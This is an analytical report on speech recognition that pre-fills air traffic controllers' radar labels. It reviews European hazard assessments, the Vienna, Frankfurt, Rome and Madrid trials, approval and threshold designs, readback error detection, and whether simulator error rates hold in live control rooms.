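The mistake was in the speech, because the controller said 250 when he should have said 280. With pre-filling, the software would presumably have entered 250, and he and his colleagues could then have seen that it did not match the agreement. In this respect, the incident supports pre-filling, since manual entry hid the slip.

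But a recognition error could create the same mismatch between the level spoken on the radio and the level in the label. In the incident, controllers who expected 280 and saw it on the screen overlooked the mismatch even though the pilot read out the true level.

The Swiss Accident Investigation Board attributes the late conflict alerts to the limits of alerting systems when aircraft converge vertically, so the incident is not evidence that an entry suppressed an alert. The Board also found that an alarm comparing the entered level with the one the crew had selected would have sounded more than three minutes before the incident. The Swiss service provider Skyguide introduced such an alarm in Zurich and Geneva in December 2013, after the Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Safety recommendation no. 462* (2013). A single incident does not show how often wrong entries contribute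 to close calls, with or without speech recognition.

### The European hazard assessment

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues carried out the main safety assessment of speech recognition for controllers. The European assessment method covers both how much a new system improves safety when it works and how much risk it adds when it fails. Their paper concentrates on the risk from failures.

The team and experts from the field went step by step through four uses of the technology. The software could highlight an aircraft when its pilot called or when the controller addressed it, list the controller's commands in a separate window, or pre-fill them. The experts looked for points at which something could go wrong, and found eight hazards:

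| Hazard | Main effect the team expected |
|---|---|
| The software responds late | The controller concentrates on one flight while waiting |
| It misses a pilot's callsign | The controller has to search the screen |
| It misses the callsign in a controller's transmission | Negligible |
| It highlights the wrong aircraft when a pilot calls | The controller may give the clearance to the wrong flight |
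| It highlights the wrong aircraft when the controller speaks | Negligible |
| It misses a command | The controller enters it by hand |
| It shows a wrong command or one that nobody gave | The controller has to notice and correct it |
| It shows a command for the wrong aircraft | The controller or a monitoring aid has to notice |

The workshop's participants, who included three controllers, then rated all eight hazards in the least serious of five classes, "no immediate effect on safety". This class has no limit on how often a hazard may occur. In the other four classes, a hazard must occur less than once in a billion flight hours if it can cause an accident, once in a million for a serious incident, once in 100,000 for a major incident and once in 1,000 for a significant incident.

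The team then drew fault trees, which start from a hazard and branch down to its possible causes. For example, a wrong command can arise because the controller speaks unintelligibly, or because the software misrecognises a clear command or attaches the command to the wrong callsign. The team set requirements to prevent these causes or limit their effects. In a second analysis, they worked upwards from failures of individual software components.

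The resulting requirements include a command recognition rate above 85% and a command error rate below 2.5% for controllers' speech, and rates above 75% and below 5%, respectively, for pilots' speech. Controllers must also be able to correct or reject a value and switch the system off.

The team based these percentages on operational needs rather than on a tolerable number of accidents, because the fifth class has no such limit. A system that meets them should be accurate enough for controllers to work with, but nobody has calculated how many incidents an error rate of 2.5% would cause.

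Another requirement, which gets less attention, is that recognition rates should not differ significantly between command types that controllers use often, for example those that make up more than 1% of commands. In Vienna, the software failed on 5% of altitude commands and 13% of waypoint commands, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Unless "significantly" is meant more loosely than in statistics, the Vienna system did not meet this requirement.

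### How far the finding of no safety effect can be trusted

The workshop had three main reasons for its ratings. The first is that the pilot follows the spoken clearance, which is correct and makes most label errors harmless.

The second reason is that controllers already deal with similar problems, such as entering a value for the wrong aircraft by hand. This is a good argument that pre-filling adds few new kinds of error, but it does not show that the existing kinds are harmless. In the Swiss incident, a mismatch that arose during manual entry went unnoticed until the aircraft were dangerously close.

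This reasoning is least convincing for the fourth hazard in the table. If the software highlights the wrong aircraft when a pilot calls, the controller may address that aircraft, and its pilot may obey. The error then affects the flight path without involving a label. The workshop participants expected the pilot's readback or the planning controller to clear up the confusion, and they considered the risk similar to today's mix-ups between callsigns. They may be right, but it is odd that this hazard has the same rating as a late display. A centre can avoid the hazard by introducing pre-filling without the highlighting of pilots' calls.

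The third reason is that monitoring aids will soon detect a command entered for the wrong aircraft. They would soon detect one entered for DLH457 if it was flying level at 180, but might take two minutes if it was already descending. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues also acknowledge that if speech recognition feeds other safety tools, such as conformance monitoring or conflict detection, the interactions may need a separate detailed assessment. They therefore rely on monitoring aids to catch wrong entries without examining how those entries affect tools that use them.

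The result depends heavily on the choice of class. Two wrong callsigns an hour, with about 21 aircraft present, amount to one in roughly 11 flight hours. If the workshop had rated the wrong-aircraft hazard one class higher, the limit would have been one in 1,000 flight hours, and the Vienna software's error rate would have been about 90 times that limit. The fifth class may still be right for most of these errors, but three controllers are unlikely to have seen one of the rare errors that coincide with a conflict.

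The Vienna controllers did not think that the system made human error more likely. Their average rating was 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 was the worst. This feedback is useful, but it covers only normal work.

### The Frankfurt apron trial

Apron controllers direct aircraft between their parking stands and the runway area. In summer 2022, fourteen of them tested speech recognition in a simulator of Frankfurt Airport. The main account of the test is *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (2023), by Kleinert, Ohneiser and colleagues.

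The trial lasted five days. Each day, three controllers worked side by side in the east, centre and west of the apron, each with a simulation pilot. The runs lasted 30 minutes and contained as much traffic as the airport could realistically handle in an hour in 2019. The controllers had speech recognition in only some runs. The software entered taxi routes, stopping points, instructions to give way and similar commands into a commercial system for guiding ground traffic.

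During the trial, the software recognised 88.7% of commands. It had no signal from the transmit button, so it sometimes split transmissions in the wrong place. The paper's main figure, 91.8%, comes from processing the recordings again with the transmissions correctly separated. Even then, the software got 3.2% of commands wrong, which is within the project's own limit of 5% but above the 2.5% in the European requirements.

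### Which commands need approval

Before the trial, Kleinert and colleagues had expected the software to enter harmless commands directly and the controller to approve any that could endanger an aircraft. Approval takes effort, so the team wanted to require it only where necessary. They used a standard method called Software Failure Modes, Effects, and Criticality Analysis to decide which commands needed it.

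A team of experts selected the software functions that mattered most for safety or for the controllers' work, or that carried a high risk of programming errors. They considered how each function could do the wrong thing, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or mishandle data. They also checked 26 common causes of failure and some specific ones, such as misidentifying the callsign of an aircraft under the controller's responsibility.

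The experts then scored each combination of failure and cause on three ten-point scales:

- how severe the effects would be
- how likely the failure was
- how likely somebody was to detect it in time

They calculated a risk priority number from these scores. In the usual version of the method, this number is the product of the three scores and ranges from 1 to 1,000. A high detection score means that people would probably *not* notice the error in time. If the risk priority number was high enough, the controller would have to approve the command.

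A known weakness of the method is that it can give very different failures the same score. An almost fatal failure that is very rare and moderately hard to detect might score 9 × 1 × 6 = 54, and a minor nuisance that happens often and is easier to notice might score 3 × 6 × 3 = 54, though most people would want to know more about the first. Kleinert and colleagues mention changes that other researchers have proposed to address the method's shortcomings. They report the outcome without the individual scores, so it is hard to judge how close any command came to needing approval.

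No failure reached the level that would have required action. The software therefore entered every command directly, except those that failed its plausibility checks. For example, it rejected an instruction for an arriving aircraft to taxi to a runway.

The most critical command was the handover of an aircraft to another controller. If the software carried out a handover by mistake, the aircraft would no longer be assigned to the controller directing it, and the software would discard all of that controller's later commands for it. The team considered the mistake easy to see and added a button to undo it with one click.

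Kleinert and colleagues had not expected such a favourable result, and they attribute it to the working environment. Apron controllers are not responsible for the runways, where mistakes have the worst consequences and higher speeds leave less time to notice them. The system also had no automatic alerts, so a wrong entry could not distract the controller with a false alarm. Kleinert, Shetty and colleagues explain in *Apron Controller Support by Integration of Automatic Speech Recognition* that many such systems warn of hazardous situations, but the team left alerts out to imitate the system that Frankfurt's controllers knew.

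The result is plausible for that apron, but it does not carry over to a tower or an approach unit, and the paper predicts a different result where these limits do not apply. The result may not last even for aprons, because European rules now require complex airports to introduce systems that monitor clearances, and those systems need the entries to do so.

### Errors that nobody has a reason to correct

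In the preliminary simulations, the Frankfurt team noticed that controllers without speech recognition did not make all the required entries, and that controllers with it did not correct all of its errors. Kleinert and colleagues explain that leaving an entry out or uncorrected had no direct consequences for the controller as long as the simulation pilot followed the spoken instruction.

With speech recognition, the controllers' manual entries fell by a factor of more than six and the simulation pilots' by a factor of 2.5. However, the controllers' counts with and without speech recognition don't show how many entries they should have made. The team considers the pilots' figures more meaningful because a pilot who left out an entry or a correction would make the simulated aircraft wait or go the wrong way. The two factors also differ partly because pilots need some mouse clicks just to look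 up information. The team did not count the errors that remained in the controllers' system, so there is no residual error rate from Frankfurt to compare with Vienna's.

Wrong entries are mostly harmless because the pilot follows the controller's voice, but for the same reason controllers have little incentive to correct them. If the centre later connects a conflict alert to the entries, correcting them will become important, even though leaving one uncorrected will still seem to have no consequences almost every time.

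When a conflict alert uses cleared levels, a wrong entry can prevent a true alarm as well as cause a false one. One Frankfurt controller thought that if the software misunderstood something, "the worst thing that can happen is false alarms", which was a reasonable view of the apron system.

Another controller pointed out that in some runs the software sent its commands, including wrong ones, straight to the simulated aircraft, whereas a real pilot would not carry out a command that nobody had spoken. If a centre sent clearances to the cockpit by data link directly from pre-filled labels, it would lose that protection, and a wrong entry could change how a real aircraft flies.

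The Frankfurt analysis and the European assessment both found no serious hazard, but for partly opposite reasons. In the European assessment, Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues rely on monitoring aids to catch bad entries. The Frankfurt result was favourable partly because Frankfurt had no alerts that bad entries could disrupt. A centre whose alerts use the label can't rely on the Frankfurt result, and it can rely on the European one only after checking how its alerts behave when the label is wrong.

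## How the design of the check changes what is caught

Controllers have limited attention, and designers decide how much of it checking takes up. They choose whether controllers must click to confirm a value before it takes effect, and how plausible a value must be before the software shows it. They can also have software do part of the checking, ideally using data from a source other than the controller's speech.

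### When silence counts as approval

In the Vienna trial, new values appeared in purple and turned green when the controller confirmed them, or after ten seconds if the controller left them alone. A green value therefore did not show whether the controller had read it and agreed or had merely not objected. Controllers made a transmission every eleven seconds on average, so the ten seconds often ran out just as they began to speak to the next aircraft. Because all new values were purple, the display could not single out wrong ones, although Helmke and colleagues write in their abstract that controllers "are only prompted to make corrections" when the output is wrong.

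A system can instead wait for approval before a value takes effect, either for every command or only for critical ones. Suppose controllers give 1,000 commands, the software is as accurate as in Vienna, and the controllers overlook one in ten of the values it shows. Suppose also that altitude commands (31% of the commands in Vienna) are the critical ones and that the error rate is the same for all commands. The table shows what happens to the overlooked values.

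| Rule | Wrong values that stand | Correct values that never take effect |
|---|---|---|
| No approval, or automatic approval after ten seconds | 2 | 0 |
| Approval needed for altitudes only | 2 | 29 |
| Approval needed for every command | 0 | 93 |

Requiring controllers to approve every entry keeps two wrong values out of the labels but leaves 93 entries missing. Manual entry left only 70 errors per 1,000 commands in the Vienna recount. For values that controllers overlook, universal approval is safer only if a wrong entry does about 40 times as much harm as a missing one. That is conceivable for an altitude that feeds a conflict alert, but hard to imagine for a speed.

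If controllers click out of habit and approve every value without reading it, no values go missing, but the two wrong ones remain uncorrected. The published click counts from Vienna cover new values, not confirmations, so they do not show how often this happened. Evidence from other work suggests that it would be common. Physicians signed dictated notes that still contained rows of question marks, and the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no significant difference to Skitka's participants. In Vienna, one click also confirmed every purple value in a label, and the average transmission contained 1.4 values. A controller who had read a correct heading could therefore approve a wrong altitude with the same click.

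Approval also takes time. The Vienna controllers made about 316 transmissions an hour. If approving each one took a one-second click, the clicks would add up to about five minutes an hour, a third of the mouse work that pre-filling saved.

Asking controllers to approve only critical commands reduces clicking and probably also the habit of approving without checking. The Frankfurt team had planned to do this but found no command critical enough. A centre whose conflict alert uses cleared levels might well decide that level commands are. It could also display each new level immediately but withhold it from the alert until the controller confirms it. Until then, the alert would use the old level, which is no safer if the new one is correct.

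A simpler improvement is to show timed-out values in a separate colour. Colleagues could then see which values nobody had confirmed, and anyone studying the recordings later could tell checked entries from ignored ones.

### An exercise with explicit approval

Leonardo, an Italian manufacturer of air traffic control systems, tested explicit approval in Rome in May 2022. Six Italian controllers, working two at a time, handled simulated en-route traffic over Bulgaria in 40-minute runs. The software filled in a command window, and the command took effect only when the controller accepted it with the mouse.

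The validation report by SESAR Joint Undertaking gives an average workload of 2.0 without speech recognition and 4.1 with it, on a scale from 1 to 10. A second questionnaire also showed higher workload with speech recognition, at 6.6 out of 20 compared with 4.2 without it. The project required workload to be equal or better with speech recognition. The report still marks this criterion as met, because five of the six controllers found that the system helped to keep workload acceptable.

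The rise in workload does not show that approval itself is a burden, because controllers also had to operate a pedal or key for the speech recogniser as well as the radio, and they complained about delays. Accuracy was also poor. The reported command recognition rate of 76.7% counts only the callsign and the type of command. For complete commands, the report's table lists 302 recognised out of 584, or 52%, though one row is inconsistent and correcting it could raise the total to about 55%. Only 33 of 122 climb commands were recognised in full, mostly because the software missed the flight level. With so many incomplete commands, controllers were mainly repairing the software's output rather than checking it.

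The logs of manual corrections were not available afterwards, so the team had to rely on the controllers' own estimates. The exercise therefore provides little evidence about whether controllers catch more errors when they have to approve each entry, which is the main reason given for requiring approval.

### The confidence threshold

The software withholds a result when its plausibility falls below a set threshold, and a designer can also change the mix of errors that reaches the controller by moving that threshold. Raising it leaves the controller with fewer wrong values but more missing ones.

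To choose a threshold, one has to decide how many gaps are as bad as one wrong value. Helmke and colleagues used a version of the F-score that, written out in terms of counts, is

1.25 × correct / (1.25 × correct + 0.25 × missed + wrong)

One wrong command therefore lowers the score as much as four missed ones. On this measure, the best threshold for callsigns was between 70% and 80%, higher than for whole commands. In the Frankfurt data, it was 95%.

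The four-to-one ratio is a judgement about what controllers want, not a measurement of harm. A safety-based rule would also take account of how well people catch each kind of failure. Let *p* be the probability that a value is correct, *w* the share of wrong values that controllers catch, *g* the share of gaps that they fill, and *h* the harm of an uncaught wrong value relative to an unfilled gap. Showing the value then does less expected harm than withholding it if

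(1 − *p*)(1 − *w*)*h* < 1 − *g*

With the rough Vienna estimates of 52% for *w* and 62% for *g*, the software should show a value that is more than 21% likely to be correct if both failures are equally harmful. This threshold rises to 80% if a wrong value is four times as harmful, and to 92% if it is ten times as harmful. These are true probabilities, which the software's scores may not match. The right threshold may therefore be much higher for altitudes than for speeds, and a single setting for all commands is hard to justify on safety grounds.

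### The Spanish exercise

The Spanish air navigation service provider ENAIRE, the manufacturer Indra and the research centre CRIDA chose an extreme design in which the system did not pre-fill any labels. *Automatic Flight Callsign Identification on a Controller Working Position* (García, Albarrán and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system compared callsigns spoken by controllers and pilots with the list of flights. When it matched a complete callsign, it drew a flashing white circle around the aircraft for five seconds. It also listed the controllers' commands in a separate window.

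Two controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, worked six runs in a simulation of Madrid's airspace in November 2021, two without speech recognition and four with it. Because this test was small, the team also ran the software on 449 recordings from live operations. The software never chose a wrong callsign, and it recognised 84% of the controllers' callsigns in the simulation and 87% in the live recordings. For pilots, the figures were 67% and 49%.

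In the live recordings, the software recognised every callsign spoken by pilots of the Spanish airline Air Nostrum, but only 29% of those from Emirates and none from Aegean Airlines. If controllers come to rely on the circles, they may be slower to notice calls from airlines whose callsigns the software often misses.

The absence of errors is impressive, but errors are still possible under the rule. For example, the software turned "triple seven" into 37 in 84% of cases. This did no harm when the result matched no flight on the list, but if the list had included that airline's flight 37, that flight would have received the circle. The sample is also limited, and software that picked the wrong aircraft once in 150 callsigns would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistake in 449 recordings. If the 1,139 simulated transmissions are included, the same chance applies to an error rate of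 about one in 500, or slightly higher because some transmissions contained only noise or no callsign.

The Vienna system, with its more permissive settings, recognised 97.8% of callsigns and got 0.6% wrong. Per 1,000 callsigns, that is about 16 gaps and six errors, compared with 130 to 160 gaps and no errors for the Spanish controllers' speech. The Vienna system therefore had roughly 20 fewer gaps for each additional wrong callsign. The two systems also differed in their software and airspace, so lowering the threshold in the Spanish system might avoid fewer gaps per wrong callsign.

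The two controllers were willing to accept an occasional wrong callsign in return for more recognition, perhaps because they had seen many gaps and no errors. In the 2019 trial with the Thales display, controllers saw many wrong entries, which led the researchers to prefer gaps. People seem to object most to the kind of failure they have just dealt with, so a service provider should let controllers try several settings before asking which they prefer.

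The controllers particularly valued the circles for pilots' calls, which draw attention to an aircraft whose pilot wants something. A wrong circle is also most dangerous for these calls. The controllers did not see highlighting triggered by their own speech as a safety tool, though they thought it would help a colleague who was taking over or supervising a trainee. In the Leonardo exercise, by contrast, all six controllers liked a function that highlighted an aircraft when they said its callsign, and thought it could guard against confusing similar callsigns.

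### Making a gap visible

Unlike the Vienna label, the Spanish command window still listed a command when the software could not identify the callsign. It showed "NO_IND" in place of the callsign, with the transcribed words beside it, so the controller could see that something was missing.

A radar label could also mark a missing entry with a question mark. The Vienna software recognised a larger share of callsigns than of commands, so in most cases in which it entered no value, it had probably still identified the aircraft and could have marked its label. Controllers would then see that an entry was needed, rather than having to notice the gap unaided.

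It is hard to tell a missed command from small talk. One clue is how many words the software could not assign to any command. In the Vienna recordings, only 2.8% of words were left over in this way, so they would be a useful warning sign. The share was 10.2% among London controllers and 20.6% among Icelandic ones, because they phrased things more freely. For these controllers, a question mark after every transmission with leftover words would soon become a nuisance.

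### Colour, place and delay

Controllers have to see an entry before they can check it. The hidden fourth line of the Vienna label is the clearest example of bad placement. In the Leonardo exercise, controllers asked for stronger colours and wanted the correction menu next to the aircraft concerned. Four of the six did not find the system's feedback adequate and clear. The Spanish controllers wanted to know whether a circle came from their own voice or a pilot's.

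Stronger signals can interfere with controllers' main task. In a simulator experiment on notifications, a pulsating box around the aircraft, concentric circles and a dimmed background all led to faster detection, with no missed notifications. But the circles and the dimmed background made controllers worse at their main task, while the box did not. A pre-filling system produces several hundred values an hour, so even a signal that doesn't interfere could lose its effect if it accompanied all of them.

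Delay matters because the controller soon turns to something else. In the Spanish exercise, the circle appeared 0.93 seconds after a callsign at the end of a transmission, which the controllers found adequate. When the callsign came at the beginning, the circle took 3.02 seconds, which they found too slow. Part of that wait was the time needed to say the callsign, because it was measured from the start of the transmission. Pilots put the callsign first when they make a new call, which is when the circle is most useful.

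*Early Callsign Highlighting using Automatic Speech Recognition to Reduce Air Traffic Controller Workload* reports that software can identify a callsign within a second of its being spoken, while the transmission continues. The software recognised 93.8% of callsigns in live recordings from London.

Controllers may also stop using a slow system. In another exercise in the SESAR Joint Undertaking report, Norwegian and Italian controllers used spoken commands to operate a display of airspace sectors. The responses took so long that the controllers did not use the commands in situations where they could have been very useful. When pre-filling is delayed, a controller who glances at the label too early also sees the old value and may not look again.

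### Prompting a controller who has not looked

A system could track the controller's eyes and highlight only the values the controller has not looked at, rather than making every value more conspicuous. An unread value would trigger a cue instead of turning green after ten seconds. This is a form of attention guidance, which compares where a person is looking with where they should be looking.

In simulator trials of attention guidance, controllers felt well supported by unobtrusive visual cues and wanted them in their own workplaces. The cues drew attention to traffic events, so the trials do not show how many more wrong label entries controllers would catch.

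A rough calculation suggests that gaze alone is a poor trigger for prompts. The Vienna software produced about 430 values an hour. If controllers failed to look at one in ten within the time limit, they would get 43 prompts an hour, and about one of these would concern a wrong value. It would be better to prompt only if a value is unread and is also either critical or low in plausibility. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues recommend research on attention guidance, but neither of the exercises in their paper tested it.

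A controller who looks at a wrong value without taking it in would get no prompt. Li, Li and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Gaze* that people can also notice an alert at the edge of their vision without looking directly at it. A controller who checked a correct value this way would get an unnecessary prompt.

### Comparing the entry with the cockpit

Many aircraft transmit the altitude that the crew has selected on the autopilot panel. Software on the ground can compare this with the cleared level in the label and warn the controller if the two differ. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues recommend this comparison as a way to find wrong entries. Unlike a second look by the controller, it uses a value that the crew entered after hearing the clearance.

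In the table, the controller means to clear an aircraft from flight level 200 to 140.

| What goes wrong | Spoken | In the label | Selected by the crew | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software enters a wrong level | 140 | 160 | 140 | warns |
| The software enters nothing | 140 | 200 | 140 | warns |
| The pilot mishears | 140 | 140 | 160 | warns, though the label is right |
| The software and the pilot make the same mistake | 140 | 160 | 160 | silent |
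| The controller says the wrong level | 160 | 160 | 160 | silent |

If the software enters a level for the wrong aircraft, comparing each label with the level the crew selected can trigger warnings for both aircraft, since neither label matches. The comparison can therefore catch both a missing entry and an entry in a label the controller is not looking at, which are the two errors controllers are worst placed to notice.

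The last row shows a drawback of pre-filling. In the near-collision over Switzerland, this comparison would have given an early warning because the controller had entered one level and spoken another. With pre-filling, the label would presumably have shown the spoken level too, and there would have been no alarm. Manual entry makes the controller express the same intention twice, so a slip in either the speech or the entry shows up as a difference. Pre-filling removes the manual entry, so a centre that introduces it needs another way to find slips of the tongue, such as comparing the spoken level with the level agreed between sectors.

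The comparison also has practical limits. It must allow the crew time to select the new level, or it would warn after every clearance. On final approach, crews usually select the altitude they would need to break off the landing, which is unrelated to the last clearance. For headings and speeds, the standard surveillance data contain the aircraft's actual values, not the ones the crew has selected, so a difference appears only once the aircraft should have turned or slowed down.

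Of the 198 errors left in the Vienna labels with pre-filling, 34 were in altitudes. Even a perfect comparison of altitudes would have removed only about a sixth of the errors, though these were probably the most important ones.

### Software that checks the pilot's readback

Controllers listen for mistakes in pilots' readbacks, and software that recognizes both speakers' words could check for mistakes the controller misses. The controller still does the original task, so they are no worse off when the software fails, as long as they keep listening.

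*Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which en-route controllers noticed 90% of readback errors, tower controllers 63% and approach controllers only 50%.

The software has to turn the controller's instruction and the pilot's readback into commands and compare those rather than the words, because "nineteen eight" and "one one nine decimal eight" can be the same radio frequency, and pilots often leave out units. It also has to work out who is speaking, but about a quarter of readbacks in live traffic contain no callsign or only part of one. Among wrong readbacks, which the software is meant to catch, the share is 42%.

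The project behind the paper aimed to detect at least half of the errors, with at most one false alarm in ten alarms. This is difficult because readback errors are rare, with estimates ranging from fewer than one in a hundred transmissions to one in sixteen. If 2% of readbacks are wrong, 10,000 readbacks contain 200 errors. Detecting half of them gives 100 correct alarms, so the system could raise at most 11 false alarms on the 9,800 correct readbacks. An earlier system for control towers would have flagged one in ten readbacks. At least four out of five of its alarms would have been false, which its developers considered unacceptable.

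Software that is accurate enough for pre-filling may be far too inaccurate for checking readbacks. The European requirements allow command error rates of 2.5% for controllers and 5% for pilots. At those rates, the 9,800 correct readbacks would produce about 720 false alarms if each contained one command and every misrecognition caused a mismatch. If there were also 100 correct alarms, almost nine out of ten alarms would be false.

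About 245 of those false alarms would still be useful for pre-filling, because the software would have misrecognised the controller and the label would be wrong. If the alert meant "check the label and the readback", roughly 40% of the alarms would point to a real problem. That is still a poor rate, but the pilot's readback takes no extra work and gives the software a second version of nearly every clearance.

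Whether such an aid makes control safer also depends on how much less carefully controllers listen once they have it. Suppose that it detects half of all errors, independently of the controller, and that controllers act on every alarm. Approach controllers detect 50% of errors alone, so they cannot do worse with the aid, even if they stop listening altogether. En-route controllers detect 90% alone. If their own detection falls below 80% once they have the aid, they and the software together miss more errors than the controllers did before. The aid is therefore less risky in approach control than in en-route control, provided that it does not produce too many false alarms.

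Helmke and colleagues propose a cautious display that shows a possible error in yellow and turns it red only if nobody corrects it within a few seconds. The controller can open the warning to see the text or ignore it, and after a set time it disappears and counts as acknowledged. This again counts silence as approval, so the log should not list a warning as read just because it timed out.

### Sending the clearance as text

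With data link, the controller selects the aircraft and the value, then sends the clearance as a text message instead of speaking it. The crew reads it on a screen and replies that they will comply or that they cannot. The same entry creates the message and updates the controller's record, so the two cannot differ through a misheard number or a failure to update the label. Most of the errors counted in Vienna could not occur with data link.

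The remaining errors are more dangerous. If the controller picks level 160 instead of 140, the label shows 160 and the aircraft flies to 160. Comparing the label with the level selected in the cockpit does not reveal the error, because the two match. If a descent instruction goes to the wrong aircraft, that aircraft will descend unless its crew finds the instruction odd and asks about it. Colleagues and other pilots also cannot overhear a text message, so fewer people have a chance to notice the error.

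Delay limits where controllers can use data link. The message has to reach the aircraft, and a busy crew has to read it, agree on it and reply. This delay is acceptable for a change of radio frequency or a climb during cruise. Data link works poorly for approach control, where a turn that comes half a minute late can disrupt the sequence or the separation between aircraft. Controllers will therefore keep speaking urgent clearances and will have to record them some other way.

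The Leonardo exercise combined the two techniques. Controllers spoke a data link command, the software filled in the message, and the controllers approved it before sending it. Four of the six controllers were generally satisfied with how speech recognition and data link worked together, but they said their work was much slower than with ordinary radio and data link.

Speech input removes much of data link's advantage because words can be misrecognized again, and a wrong value that the controller overlooks goes to the cockpit. Automatic approval after ten seconds is defensible for a label, but a person should send any message to an aircraft. If the controller forgets to send it, the aircraft keeps to its last clearance. This can also cause a conflict, but the label still matches what the aircraft is doing.

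## Whether simulator results hold in live control rooms

The error counts from Vienna and Düsseldorf come from simulators, where each controller used pre-filling for a few hours at most and no real aircraft depended on the labels. In a live control room, controllers would use it for years, and the software might recognize their speech less accurately.

### Deployments and trials in late 2026

In 2024, DLR licensed its speech recognition technology to EML, an IT company in Heidelberg, for commercial development. According to SESAR JU, the first planned use is for apron controllers at Frankfurt. In the 2022 Frankfurt trial, the software entered taxi routes and other commands directly, so the planned system would probably pre-fill entries in live use. Ohneiser, who submitted his thesis in December 2024, wrote that safety certification was still to come and that he hoped for live use before the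 end of the decade.

Researchers rate a technology's maturity from 1 to 9. Pre-filling for approach control has reached level 6, meaning it has been demonstrated in a realistic environment, which in Vienna was a simulator. SESAR JU's *D4.1.120-PJ.10-W2-96 ASR TRL6 Contextual Note* leaves further work to industrialisation and deployment. Level 7 normally requires a demonstration in the operational environment, and only that would test whether the Vienna result holds in a live control room. SESAR JU's *Tower controllers reduce workload with enhanced speech recognition* lists a similar system for control towers at level 4.

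Other recent projects use speech recognition for different purposes. *Contract Towers to Adopt AI Technology* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Midwest ATC, which runs more than 100 air traffic control facilities in the United States and abroad, plans to search radio transcripts with an AI model from Archer Aviation. Its staff would use them for investigations, quality reviews and training, but the companies have given no starting date. Archer is also working on live transcripts for a cockpit app, partly to help private pilots spot readback errors. Halldale's *AI Voice Technology Enhances Air Traffic Simulation* describes a product for training simulators. Frequentis, an Austrian supplier of control room systems, tested automated two-way radio communication in more than 100 simulator runs, with feedback from 12 controllers.

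None of these uses fills in labels for a working controller, so their success or failure would be weak evidence about pre-filling. For example, a transcript with a few wrong words can still help an investigator, because the investigator can replay the recording. Tests on recordings from live control rooms are more relevant.

### The same software on simulated and live speech

Helmke and colleagues ran the same framework on controllers' speech from two simulators and two live operations. The last column shows how well the framework extracted commands from perfect transcripts, so those results exclude speech recognition errors.

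| Recordings | Word error rate | Commands recognised from a perfect transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna approach, simulator | 3.1% | 99.1% |
| Frankfurt apron, simulator | 3.2% | 97.1% |
| London, live | 1.8% | 92.3% |
| Iceland, live | 3.1% | 92.2% |

The live controllers' words were no harder to recognise than those in the simulators, so background noise seems to be a minor problem on the controllers' side. However, the software had more trouble extracting the meaning of what they said. Even when it had every word right, it failed on 7.7% of the London commands, compared with 0.9% in Vienna. Callsigns account for only a small part of this gap, because the software identified 98.4% of them in London. The live controllers' freer phrasing probably accounts for more.

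Transcription errors add to these failures. CORDIS's *Better automatic speech recognition for safer air traffic control* reports a command recognition rate of over 85% for controllers in the project that collected the live recordings. The live failure rate was therefore probably between 8% and 15%, compared with 7.5% in the Vienna trial. If controllers caught half of the failures, 5% of entries would be wrong or missing at a failure rate of 10%, and 7.5% at a rate of 15%, slightly more than the 7.0% for manual entry in the Vienna recount.

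These estimates may be too pessimistic. They cover all commands, and about a quarter of the commands in the Vienna recordings did not belong in the label. The live recordings also date from 2020, and newer software may handle free phrasing better. Ohneiser reports that controllers who saw the benefits of speech recognition began to speak more clearly and keep closer to standard phrases. The London and Icelandic controllers had no such incentive, because the researchers processed their speech afterwards.

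### New speakers and new airspace

In Vienna, the word error rate ranged from 0.7% to 8.2% between controllers, and three of the twelve had clearly worse command recognition than the rest. Even if the twelve were a random sample, the share of such controllers in a large centre could be from about 5% to 57% (a 95% confidence interval). A provider therefore needs to measure recognition for each controller before relying on it.

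Moving the software to new airspace can reduce its accuracy more than changing the speaker. For their trials with simulation pilots, Helmke and colleagues reused the Vienna speech-to-text models for en-route traffic over northern Germany. The simulator and microphones were the same, but in the first trials the word error rate was 8.1% and the software recognised only 68% of commands. It recognised 18% of instructions to fly directly to a waypoint, because most of the local names were new to the models.

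By April 2024, after the team had improved the handling of rare words, the software recognised 40.9% of these instructions, but the error rate for them rose from 8.2% to 19.3%. An update can therefore help controllers with more commands but also give them more wrong values to find. Providers should test each update for wrong values as well as for the number of commands recognised.

### What the simulations left out

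Ohneiser describes several limits of these simulations. Controllers get little training and see few scenarios, and they have no colleagues to coordinate with at the same position or in the next sector. Trials usually have about ten participants. A sample of 1,000, common in telephone surveys, would require half of all German controllers.

The table gives a judgement of how each omission probably affected the Vienna comparison.

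| What the trial left out | Likely effect in live use | Method the omission favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Months of practice with pre-filling | Quicker corrections, but perhaps less checking | Unclear |
| Months of practice with the manual display | Fewer forgotten entries | Pre-filling |
| Emergencies and bad weather | Unusual phrases and less time for entries or checks | Unclear |
| Background noise | More recognition errors | Pre-filling, slightly |
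| Departures, overflights and private flights | More callsigns to confuse, and sometimes another language | Pre-filling |
| Colleagues in the same or next sector | More interruptions, but also more people to notice a mistake | Unclear |
| People and alerts relying on the entries | More care with both methods | Unclear |
| Software breakdowns | Sudden return to manual entry | Pre-filling |

The effect of emergencies is uncertain because they make both methods harder. In Düsseldorf, pre-filling helped more in the scenario with an emergency flight and a runway closure than in the scenario without them. This is mildly reassuring, but the scenarios also differed in other ways, and an average over an hour may not show what happened during the emergency itself.

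In the simulator, leaving a label wrong had no consequences. If live controllers took more care and halved their errors with both methods, the Vienna error rates would fall from 7.0% to 3.5% with manual entry and from 3.1% to about 1.6% with pre-filling. Pre-filling would still leave fewer than half as many errors as manual entry, but it would prevent only half as many as in the trial. Extra care might also reduce errors more with manual entry than with pre-filling, because a careful controller can avoid forgetting an entry but may still not notice a value that the software has put in another aircraft's label.

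The prototypes were less robust than operational software must be, and Ohneiser writes that researchers occasionally had to restart a run. The Vienna team could repeat its failed run, but a live centre must keep handling traffic when the software fails.

### Whether checking gets worse over months

Each Vienna controller used pre-filling for 70 minutes in the measured runs. With months of experience, controllers might learn the software's typical mistakes and catch more of them. They might also get used to the software being right and check less. A decline in checking seems more likely, given the laboratory research on complacency, but those experiments lasted only hours.

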